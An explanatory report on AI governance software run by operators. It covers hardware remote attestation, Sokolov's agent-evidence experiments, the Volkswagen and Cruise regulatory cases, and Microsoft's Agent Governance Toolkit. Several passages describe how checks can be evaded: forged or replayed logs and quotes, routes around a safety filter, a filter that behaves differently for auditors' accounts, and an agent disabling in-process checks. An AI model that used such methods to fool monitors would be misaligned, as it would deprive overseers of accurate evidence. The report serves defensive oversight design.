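# Whether outsiders can trust AI governance software run by the operator, and when hardware attestation is needed

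## The trust problem and how remote attestation works

AI governance software decides what an AI system may do, filters its inputs and outputs, and records its actions. The company or state that runs the AI system (the operator) usually runs this software too, on machines and accounts it controls. Regulators, auditors, customers and other states rely on the software without running it, so most of what they know about it comes from the operator. Remote attestation can reduce this dependence. A chip signs a fingerprint of the software on a machine, so that someone elsewhere can check what the machine is running. Engineers developed this narrow check for ordinary computers well before anyone applied it to AI.

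Suppose an operator tells a regulator that its production service runs a particular model, which an auditor has examined, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. As proof, the operator hands over a log of every request, filter decision and answer, with a valid digital signature on each entry. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) considers a very similar case and finds the log insufficient, however well the operator keeps it. The software in question writes the log and holds the signing key, so if someone has replaced the model or changed the host machine so that the filter no longer works, the entries can still be well formed and correctly signed but describe a different service from the one that is running. This could happen without fraud if an engineer turned off a slow filter for a weekend test or an intruder took over the server.

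### What signatures and hash chains establish

The signatures rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, a change of one character gives an unrelated value, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same value. The value therefore works as a fingerprint. An auditor who hashed a very large model file in March can tell in June whether another file is identical by comparing 32 bytes. Hash functions can become weaker as new attacks are published, however. Finding two inputs with the same value under SHA-1, an older function, was meant to take at least 2^80 attempts. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, put the figure at around 2^61.5 after a series of published attacks.

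A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, normally over a hash of the message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. This check doesn't establish whether the message is true. If the operator's software signs the log entry "filter active" while the filter is off, the signature still verifies.

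A hash chain links log entries by storing in each one the hash of the entry before it. A change to entry 40 therefore produces a mismatch with the hash stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 moves the mismatch to entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. An outsider who saved the newest entry's hash on Monday can detect on Friday any change to that entry or the ones before it. This protection depends on the saved hash, because an operator with the whole log and the signing key can rewrite entry 40, recompute every later entry and sign them all again, producing a chain as consistent as the original. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft specification from August, adds that a chain alone does not stop its keeper from cutting off the end or showing different versions to different readers. A chain also does not reveal events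 that the software never logged.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The statement "the audited model runs behind a safety filter" contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The regulator may want to know whether the production machine ran the same model file and filter program, byte for byte, that the auditor examined. Hashes work well for checking this, provided that something other than the operator's own software computes and reports them.

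Verifying the filter's hash does not show that every action passed through the filter. Actions could bypass it by routes such as a test account, another server, or a direct connection to the model, and the hash would be the same. An outsider also needs evidence that no such route exists, for instance that the model accepts requests only from the filter, or that the agent cannot act without a credential that only the filter holds.

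Outsiders also need to know whether the record is complete. A log of ten thousand genuine entries looks the same whether the service handled ten thousand requests or eleven thousand. Knowing the recorder's code helps somewhat, because a reviewer can check that it writes an entry for each request it receives. But the code does not show whether some requests went elsewhere or whether the operator withheld the last part of the log file.

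Finally, the regulator presumably cares whether the software does its job. A filter that misses half of all dangerous requests can still match its expected hash, so attestation would prove only that the operator runs it unmodified. Only testing and reviewing the filter can show whether it works. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which supplies much of the vocabulary of remote attestation, acknowledges this in passing when it refers to systems "in a good state (for some value of "good")".

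Attestation gives direct evidence of which software ran. It can also help with routes and records if engineers build the rest of the system around it. Outsiders still need tests to judge whether the filter works, and attestation only assures them that test results for one copy apply to the copy in production.

### Taking the measurement out of the operator's hands

Osborn and Challener trace the hardware behind remote attestation to the malware of the late 1990s. In their view, software-only defences have a basic flaw, which is that software cannot effectively verify itself. Malware that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable it. An operator is in a stronger position than any malware because it legitimately holds the highest privileges on its machines. It can replace any checking program an outsider asks it to install with one that prints the expected answer. The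 outsider therefore needs the fingerprints, and the key that signs them, to be stored where the operator's software cannot change them. A hardware root of trust is a key and a measuring function built into a chip for this purpose.

The most common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard of most business computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wanted the TPM to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so the chip is passive. It responds to commands but does not inspect anything by itself. Its cryptographic engine signs with private keys that do not leave the chip in readable form. It also has a set of registers for measurements, which are hashes of software or configuration.

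No command sets one of these registers to a chosen value. Software can only "extend" it, and the chip then computes

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end. Say a register starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader and then an operating system kernel. The register first becomes H(0 ‖ hash of bootloader), and then the hash of that result joined to the hash of the kernel. The final value depends on each item and on the order in which they arrived. As Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain, the calculation runs only one way, so software cannot take a measurement out again. A tampered kernel whose hash is already in the register can add further measurements, but it would have to find one that happens to produce the value of an honest machine, and that search is hopeless.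 Restarting the machine does clear the register. It also starts the measuring over again.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, puts the protection inside the main processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) defines it as an environment that gives some assurance of data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor keeps the protected program's memory encrypted under a key that no other software can read, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. The processor decrypts data as the program reads it, works on it in isolation, and encrypts it again on the way out. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single process. Newer ones from AMD, Intel and Arm protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with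 its own operating system. The newer TEEs have spread partly because they need no changes to the application.

For a governance layer, the practical difference between a TPM and a TEE is how much software the outsider has to judge. A TPM normally records the start-up of the entire machine, so the outsider has to judge everything that runs on it with high privileges. A TEE measures only what runs inside it and is designed on the assumption that the host's operating system is hostile. In principle, an operator could therefore administer a server without being able to alter the filter running in its TEE.

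ANSSI judges the technology useful as an extra layer of defence but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It also points out that cloud companies often insert their own start-up code into the protected virtual machine, and that the measurements may not cover all of that code. When ANSSI wrote in October 2025, no evaluation profile under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, covered this use of TEEs. These limits matter more for AI governance than for ordinary cloud customers because the administrator is the party the regulator wants to check.

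### The procedure, from start-up to verdict

*RFC 9334* defines terms and roles for remote attestation and leaves the protocols to others. It is an informational document with the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the machine whose state is in doubt, here the operator's server. The verifier appraises what the attester sends, and the relying party, here the regulator, acts on the outcome. An endorser, typically the chip maker, vouches that the attester's hardware can measure and sign properly. A reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect from a machine that runs the agreed software.

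Everything begins with a measured start-up. When the machine powers on, the first code to run comes from memory that nobody can overwrite. Before it hands control to the bootloader, it hashes the bootloader and extends a register with the result. The bootloader does the same to the kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same to applications. In the regulator's case the sequence would have to reach the filter program and the model file, and many deployments stop well short of that. The order of operations is what gives the method its force. Each program's fingerprint is in the register before that program runs its first instruction, so a tampered program starts too late to hide. (Secure boot, which many PCs use, is a different thing. There the firmware checks the bootloader's signature before running it; measured start-up keeps a record of what ran, which an outsider can examine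 later.)

The design has two weak points. Nothing earlier can measure the first piece of code, so the outsider has to accept the manufacturer's assurance about it. Also, as Birkholz and colleagues stress, a TPM does not collect measurements, so another component has to supply them. If that component sends the hash of the audited model but loads a different one, the TPM still records and signs the audited model's hash.

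To learn the machine's state, the verifier asks for a quote, which is a statement about the current values of selected registers, signed with a key held in the chip. TEEs produce a similar report, which according to ANSSI contains a hash of the protected code, the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier for the individual chip. The verifier checks the signature, then the certificate in which the manufacturer has signed the chip's public key. Without the certificate, an operator could generate a key pair on a laptop and sign any report it liked.

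A valid quote may be out of date. The operator could run the agreed software for an hour, save the quote, install something else and send the saved quote each time the regulator asks. To prevent this, the verifier includes a nonce, a random number it has not used before, in each request, and the chip signs the nonce along with the registers. An old quote cannot contain the new nonce. *RFC 9334* also allows the verifier to check a quote's age using trustworthy clocks or time markers that a third party broadcasts.

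A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measured values may be much older. A server that started in March and answers a challenge in June signs hashes recorded in March. If an intruder changed the running program in memory in April, without making the machine load and measure a new file, the registers would still hold the same values. The verifier can ask for frequent restarts, or for software that keeps measuring after start-up, but there is always some gap between the last measurement and the present.

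Next, the verifier compares the quoted registers with the reference values. A 32-byte hash is evidence that a filter is present only if someone can connect it to a program that someone has read or tested. In the example, the auditor would hash the model and the filter during the audit and give those values to the verifier. Any update to a measured component, even a harmless security patch, changes the result, so the reference values need constant upkeep. The verifier can accept more than one approved version.

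The verifier then issues a signed verdict, which *RFC 9334* calls an attestation result. The regulator applies its own policy to the result, since one that is good enough for a low-risk service may not be good enough for a high-risk one. The result is commonly delivered in one of two ways. The operator can obtain it and present it to whoever asks, as a traveller does with a passport. Or the regulator can take the raw evidence from the operator and pass it to the verifier, as an employer sends an applicant's details out for a background check.

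One organisation can hold several of these roles. The architecture permits a regulator to act as its own verifier, which is probably the cleanest arrangement if the regulator has the skills. It also permits an operator to run the verifier and supply the reference values, but an outsider who accepted that arrangement would still be relying on the operator's word, despite the cryptography.

### Key release: from a report to a condition

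Attestation alone produces a report, and the operator can ignore a bad report or attest one compliant machine while serving the public from another. Key release on attestation partly addresses this. Someone other than the operator holds a secret that the system needs to work, and releases it only to software whose measurement has passed the check.

*RFC 9334* gives a machine-learning example in which attestation protects the manufacturer rather than outsiders. The manufacturer ships devices that contain an encrypted model and wants to keep customers from inspecting it. A protected environment in the device attests to the manufacturer's server, which sends the decryption key if the result is good. The same exchange could serve a regulator or a customer. A third party could hold the key to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and release it only to a TEE in which the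 agreed filter and model run together. Or a bank could issue an AI agent's payment credential only to an attested program that enforces spending limits. *RFC 9334* describes a similar use case, in which power-grid equipment accepts commands only from devices that can show they comply with policy.

A TPM can apply the rule locally, which engineers call sealing. Software encrypts a key so that the chip will decrypt it only while certain registers hold specified values. Osborn and Challener describe how Microsoft's BitLocker protects disk encryption keys this way, so that the disk stays locked if malware has changed the bootloader. Sealing needs no outside party at the moment of use. But whoever seals the key chooses which state is acceptable, so on an operator's machine the operator makes that choice unless the outsider arranged the sealing.

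Key release is the main way attestation can provide evidence about routes around the filter. If the agent can pay only with a credential that only the attested program has, then every payment went through that program. The argument fails if a second copy of the secret exists. An operator that trained a model normally has unencrypted weights somewhere, and encrypting one copy does not stop it from using the others. A credential issued by an outside institution is easier to control than a file the operator created. The attested program must also not leak the secret, but a measurement does not show whether its code is good enough to prevent that.

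A related technique ties the attestation to a network connection. The TEE creates an encryption key for the connection and includes it in the signed report. Checking the report and then encrypting to that key ensures that a client is communicating with the measured program, not with another server that forwarded somebody else's report. ANSSI generally recommends tying the decryption of sensitive data to attestation. In 2025, however, it found that mature software combining attestation with key delivery was still lacking and that a complete deployment required deep expertise.

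### An agent's action record bound to a quote

Sokolov's 2026 experiment combines most of these pieces on a small scale for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a payment service or a file store. It starts with what Sokolov calls an action evidence package, a signed record of what the agent did, who or what authorised the action, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Each record is chained to the one before. Sokolov likens the package to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. Investigators give more weight to the flight recorder, because the manufacturer built and sealed it and someone other than the airline opens it. Sokolov proposes keeping the package for its content and tying each record to a chip's attestation about the machine that wrote it.

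Sokolov tied the reported result to the machine's state through a field in the TPM's quote. Whoever requests a quote can supply data for this field, and the signature covers that data along with the registers. The field normally holds the nonce, which is the verifier's challenge. Sokolov combined the nonce with the SHA-256 hash of the recorded outcome, so that a single signature covered the machine's state, the challenge and the result the agent reported. One register held a measurement that stood for the model. A short program acted as the verifier, checking the signature and the supplied data and comparing the registers with values saved from a known good run. Sokolov then tried four cases.

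| Case | What Sokolov changed | What the check found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing | Signature, registers, nonce and outcome all agree | Attested |
| Swapped model measurement | Put a different value into the model's register | Signature valid, registers differ from the reference | Contested |
| Replayed quote | Sent the quote from the good run in answer to a new nonce | Nonce does not match | Expired |
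| Forged outcome | Showed a different outcome alongside the quote from the good run | Outcome does not match the signed data | Rejected |

The swapped measurement is the case closest to the regulator's worry. The agent's record named a valid authorisation, so a reviewer who had only the log would have passed it. The discrepancy appeared only in the registers. Sokolov therefore reports separate verdicts on the action's authority and on the platform, and treats "authorised, contested" as the combination the scheme is meant to expose. The replay and the forgery both failed because the supplied data in the quote did not match what the verifier calculated from its new nonce or the altered outcome.

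The experiment shows that the logic works, since the verifier distinguishes the four cases correctly. But the chip was emulated by swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM on an ordinary workstation, so the experiment offers no protection against the person who controls that workstation. The model measurement was also a stand-in, because Sokolov wrote a labelled value into the register instead of hashing a model file. The second case therefore shows that the verifier detects a changed register, but not that swapping a real model would change the register. That depends on trustworthy code that hashes the model each time it loads. Sokolov states both limits and names a study with real hardware and a properly measured model as the next step.

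Even on real hardware, attestation would not show that a record was true when the chip signed it. The forged-outcome test only catches changes made after signing. If an agent pays out 9,000 euros and its own software records 900, the hash of the false record goes into the quote and every check in the table passes. The paper's concluding claim of a path from output to origin "without taking the operator's word for any step" is therefore too strong. Sokolov's August draft states more carefully that binding a record to an attested platform does not turn a self-reported action into an independently observed fact. The outsider learns only that this record belongs with this machine state. That is a good reason to believe the record if the measured state includes the recorder and someone has reviewed the recorder's code, but in the experiment the measured state did not include the recorder. In the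 draft's payment example, the relying party checks the amount paid by comparing the record with what the payment service observed.

### Who the outsider still trusts

Attestation moves trust from the operator to other parties, a point on which Sokolov and ANSSI agree. There are at least three of them.

Outsiders must first trust the chip maker, because the whole procedure relies on its signature over the chip's key. If the maker's signing key leaks, or a government compels the maker to certify a false key, an attacker can produce quotes for machines that do not exist. Some makers also generate each chip's key outside the chip and copy it in, so for a time the key exists somewhere that an employee might reach. ANSSI notes that TEEs do not defend against attacks by the manufacturer or its supply chain. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from what TEEs defend against, which is a problem when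 the operator keeps the machine in its own building.

The outsider also depends on the verifier being honest and competent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) repeated the exercise with Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier, in place of the short checking program. Veraison approved good evidence and rejected both a swapped outcome and a damaged signature. It also approved a replayed quote, because the component that appraised TPM quotes never compared the nonce in the quote with the one issued for the session. The final result still included the session's nonce, which made it look as if freshness had been checked. Both of Veraison's TPM components had this gap, judging by their source code, while the three that Sokolov read for other kinds of hardware made the comparison. Sokolov reported the problem in June 2026, and a contributor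 proposed a partial fix within two weeks. A regulator relying on those verdicts would have accepted a validly signed quote from last month as evidence of the machine's current state.

Outsiders must also trust whoever sets the reference values, because this party decides which software counts as the agreed software. A verifier will approve a useless filter if its hash is on the list. An auditor who has examined the filter and computed the hash personally can set the values, as can a regulator with access to the code. If the operator supplies the values and nobody else has examined the software, a matching quote shows only that the machine runs what the operator chose to run. Each release needs a new review and new reference values, so an auditor who approves a version once a year cannot cover a service that changes every week.

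## Volkswagen and Cruise: regulators who relied on the operator's software and records

Car regulators have already had to decide how far to believe a company about its own software. Two cases that went badly are unusually well documented because both ended in criminal charges. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software kept emissions low during government tests and let them rise on the road. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, briefed several agencies on a serious crash without mentioning that its car had dragged the victim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its case for independent AI audits on the track record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries.

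The two failures call for different remedies. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in tests than on the road, so even the regulators' own accurate measurements misled them. Cruise's cameras recorded the crash accurately, and the dispute was over how much of the recording each agency saw and when.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California issues its own through the California Air Resources Board. According to the Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen managers, each application had to include results from the government's published test for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful pollutant in diesel exhaust. It also had to describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses something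 such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. A device that weakened the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the car from damage, counted as a defeat device, and the EPA would not certify a car that had one.

The regulators' rules required Volkswagen to list the kind of code that later caused the scandal, but they relied on Volkswagen to provide that list. Volkswagen also submitted a signed statement that its emission controls would not, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", cause unreasonable risks to health. Both agencies issued certificates based on these applications, and Volkswagen later admitted that it had left the software out of them.

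In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for stricter American emission limits. They concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software that detected the emissions test. Regulators ran the test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a stationary car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds. The sequences were public, and the software checked whether the car was following one of them. If it was, the software ran the emission controls at the level needed to pass. Otherwise it reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017).

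Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used a different version in its larger 3.0-litre engines. These cars inject a urea solution into the exhaust to remove NOx, and the software injected less of it outside the test. According to the indictment, this let Audi fit a smaller urea tank, which left more boot space, and let drivers go longer between services. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts these models' emissions at up to nine times the standard. The two engine types were in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

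Volkswagen also made the software better at detecting tests. In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. By 2014 they had changed the program so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. Volkswagen installed the new version as an update in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

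### What on-road measurement found

Repeating the standard test would never have exposed the software. In March 2014 West Virginia University published a study, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, that compared emissions on the road with emissions on the dynamometer. The two differed substantially for certain Volkswagen cars. The researchers needed only the cars and portable measuring equipment, not Volkswagen's code or records.

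Their result showed a problem but not its cause. The California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, according to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees replied with data and presentations that made the discrepancy look like an innocent mechanical problem. The company admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, according to a letter the board sent it that November (California Air Resources Board, 2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes the admission as a response to the agencies' demand for an explanation. Volkswagen told them that the cars had a second calibration, meant to run only during certification tests.

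Regulators then changed how they tested. On 25 September 2015 the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its routine oversight. California ran cars through extra tests beyond the standard cycles, which were harder for a manufacturer to write software to match. By 2 November the California Air Resources Board had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, and that day the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in 3.0-litre cars too. Later that month Volkswagen officials admitted that every 3.0-litre diesel they had sold in the United States since 2009 contained one. These cars had passed the old tests for years, and regulators caught them with the new approach in under six weeks, although Volkswagen's earlier admission had given them a good idea of where to look.

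Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. These payments were in addition to settlements worth more than $15 billion over the cars themselves. The civil agreement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road, using the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

### Attestation of the engine software

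Suppose every car had carried a hardware root of trust, and regulators could have obtained a signed measurement of its engine software. A car in the laboratory and a car on the motorway would have returned the same measurement, because they ran the same program. The measurement would also have matched the reference value on file, because Volkswagen would have supplied the certified software.

Attestation might even have made things worse, because test results for one copy of a program apply to an identical copy only if the program cannot detect testing. The same problem applies to AI governance software. An operator could write a filter that blocks every dangerous request from an auditor's account but allows most dangerous requests from other accounts. An auditor who tested this filter thoroughly, and then confirmed by attestation that production ran the identical file, would give it a clean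 report.

Attestation would therefore have needed someone to inspect the measured code carefully. According to the indictment, the internal names for the cheating software included "acoustic function", which a hurried reviewer might well have overlooked, and the more obvious "cycle beating". A reviewer who found a routine comparing the car's driving with the government's test sequence would probably have understood its purpose.

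The reviewer would also have had to answer to the regulator. People outside Volkswagen knew what the code was for, but that didn't help the regulators. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the engineering company IAV helped design, test and implement the code, and agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million.

Inspection without attestation would also have left a gap, which is probably the better argument for attestation in the Volkswagen case. A company that fed regulators misleading data for 18 months could also have given inspectors a clean copy of the source code and installed different code in its cars. A measurement computed by hardware would have let inspectors check that the cars ran the code they had read, provided that they could build the program themselves and get the same hash. The 2014 update would have changed the measurement, which would have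 shown inspectors that they needed to look again, and comparing the two versions of the code would have revealed the new steering-wheel check. The changed measurement alone would have added little, because Volkswagen had told regulators about the update and lied only about its purpose.

Regulators eventually caught Volkswagen without inspection or attestation, because anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust. For a product that outsiders can buy, tests that the software cannot detect are simpler than attestation and depend less on the manufacturer. Such tests work less well for an AI system that a company uses only internally, since outsiders cannot send it ordinary-looking requests.

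### Cruise's crash and the meetings that followed

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later explained that the car had classed the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one.

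The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what happened next in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Within minutes of the crash Cruise had a 14-second clip, which ended before the dragging. The police might otherwise have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its own premises in exchange for a copy of the clip. Cruise staff then retrieved the full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging. At 3:45 in the morning an engineer told colleagues about the car's second movement, and more than 100 employees had heard of it before the day's meetings with officials began.

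Cruise's staff were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. They decided to play the full video to officials without commentary and answer any questions. They did not plan to raise the dragging, although a company lawyer preparing for one meeting had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

The first federal briefing, at 10:30, was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects. The video kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, and the presenter paused it after the first impact and did not restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. But NHTSA had asked for a copy, and Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. At 3:30 Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, this time without technical trouble. The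 officials noticed the second movement themselves, had Cruise replay the video several times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise confirmed that it was.

Accounts still conflict over what the California DMV saw at its own meeting, at 11:30. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that it learned of the movement only from another government agency. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video, while one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff found the full video and shorter versions on the presenter's computer, but could not establish which one the presenter had played or how far it ran. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, and that connection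 problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. It also considered the question beside the point, because Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging in any case.

The DMV asked in writing for all nine camera views on 10 October. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that gave the clearest picture of the impact and the second movement. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. In its order for the commercial permit, it said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

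### The federal penalties and the question of intent

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA caused it further trouble. NHTSA requires a report within a day of certain crashes, describing what happened before, during and after. A paralegal drafted Cruise's report and later told the lawyers that he had not known about the dragging. His superiors did know, but Cruise left it out of the report it filed, about an hour after NHTSA received the video. Cruise also left it out of the ten-day update and first described it in a report on 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million and report regularly on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.

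In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence so far "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees had intentionally misled regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Ten months later, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.

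The law firm considered all of Cruise's dealings with regulators, while the criminal charge concerned a written report to one of them. The findings are hard to reconcile on that report, and the admission deserves more weight, even though companies have reasons to settle. The admission does not establish what the DMV saw.

Quinn Emanuel disclosed the limits of its investigation. Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. It also published evidence against its conclusion, including second-hand accounts that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for the investigation. Even so, an outsider who read the firm's conclusion in early 2024 as clearing the company would have been relying indirectly on the memories and records of Cruise's own people.

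### Attestation of the crash recording

None of the agencies accused Cruise of altering the footage. If attested software in the car had signed every frame, the signatures on the full video would have verified and the same arguments would have followed. Road testing, the remedy that worked at Volkswagen, would not have helped either, because it can't reveal what a company left out of a briefing. Nor would full access to test records have helped regulators at Volkswagen, since the records held accurate measurements of a car programmed to cheat on the tests.

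Direct access to the recording, though, explains much of what happened at Cruise. NHTSA and the DMV both had a video call with a bad connection, and neither heard about the dragging from Cruise. But NHTSA got its own copy by upload that afternoon and found the second movement in it. The DMV had only its officials' memories of a shared screen, and learned of the movement from NHTSA. The upload also left evidence of what Cruise had disclosed, so nobody disputes which video NHTSA received, but a forensic examination could not settle what the DMV had watched.

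A signed record could have helped with the narrower problem of knowing whether a video was complete. On the night of the crash, the car could have sent the DMV a hash of the whole recording, with a list of its cameras and its start and end times. Officials would then have known at once that a shorter clip, or one from six cameras, was not the full record. This requires a recipient outside the company but not necessarily special hardware. Hardware attestation would matter if the company might alter the recording before the car hashed it.

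Access to the video was not enough, because someone also had to watch it closely. Cruise's chief legal officer said he left the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging because he had watched the regulators' reactions more than the screen. Some employees recalled DMV officials looking away in shock. A plain written account of what happened guards against viewers missing something, so the omissions from Cruise's reports mattered even though NHTSA already had the video.

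The DMV also knew there was a recording to ask for, because firefighters had lifted the car off the woman in the middle of San Francisco and the crash was in the news that night. When a safety filter fails inside an AI company, there may be no witnesses, and a regulator with every right to see the records might never learn that it should ask for them. To give regulators access to records of such failures, the company's systems would have to send copies to someone outside automatically, before anyone inside decides whether an event is worth reporting.

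## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: enforcement inside the operator's own software

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free open-source software that restricts and records what AI agents do. The operator, meaning the company that runs the agents, installs the toolkit on its own systems, writes the rules and keeps the logs, so it controls every part of this governance layer. Microsoft has published a list of the toolkit's limits.

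Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) compares agents to untrusted programs that share a computer with few restraints. Operating systems solved that problem by requiring programs to go through a protected core, the kernel, to access anything important. Similarly, the toolkit uses code separate from the agent to allow or block the actions it requests. The alternative is to tell the model the rules and hope that it follows them. When Microsoft tested that approach internally with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, more than a quarter of the adversarial scenarios succeeded.

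### A tool call from request to log entry

Suppose a company's agent, analyst-1, tries to delete a customer's record. The model behind the agent can only request the deletion, by naming a tool such as "delete_user_record" and giving the customer's number. Normally the agent harness, the program that runs the agent, passes this request straight to the tool. The toolkit attaches to the harness and intercepts the request before it reaches the tool.

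The toolkit first identifies the agent. Each agent has its own signing key, a list of things it may do and, in Microsoft's examples, a named employee responsible for it. It also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which drops when the agent breaks rules or goes a long time without good behaviour. By default, agents that score below 400 can only read data, while those at 900 or above can change the policy.

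Next the toolkit looks up the rules. mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on Microsoft's community blog, gives analyst-1 a policy with three:

- It may not write or change any data.
- It may make at most 100 calls a minute.
- Any deletion, or any change to a production system, needs approval from two people within 30 minutes.

The first rule would presumably block the deletion outright, so this example assumes that the company has removed it. Because the tool's name starts with "delete_", the toolkit holds the request until two people approve it. If the policy had forbidden the action, the request would never have reached the tool. Besides matching names and patterns, the toolkit has a classifier designed to recognise destructive requests however the agent words them. The company edits the rules in text files, and Microsoft warns companies to review its sample rules before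 relying on them.

Once both people approve, the tool deletes the record. The toolkit checks the tool's reply for hidden instructions before the model sees it, and records the time, the agent, the action and the decision in a hash-chained log.

The toolkit's checks add very little delay, apart from the wait for approval. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, when a single agent and the toolkit run in one process, the only delay is the policy check, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Exchanges between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mainly because the toolkit must verify signatures and send data over a network. A language model usually takes far longer to answer, so an operator has little reason to turn the checks off for speed.

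### Limits that Microsoft documents

The toolkit is application-layer middleware, ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools. Microsoft states that the toolkit does not provide operating-system or hardware isolation. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a loan-processing agent that runs in the same process as the toolkit. Code in the same process generally shares memory, so an agent that managed to run its own code there might be able to disable the toolkit's checks. Companies can instead run the toolkit in a separate container beside the agent, and Microsoft recommends containers and network restrictions to catch agents that try to escape.

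If the company loads no policy, the toolkit allows every action. A developer could connect the toolkit to an agent, forget the policy files and still see the agent marked "governed" on the dashboard. To prevent this, Microsoft offers a strict mode that blocks any action not explicitly allowed by a rule. Errors are less dangerous, because the toolkit denies a request if checking the policy fails.

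The log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but the toolkit doesn't check what happened afterwards. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* allows log entries to include an outcome, but the default value is "success", so that value may mean only that nobody entered anything else. The specification also prioritizes speed over completeness. By default, if more than 1,024 events are waiting for export, the toolkit discards the oldest ones and counts how many it has dropped.

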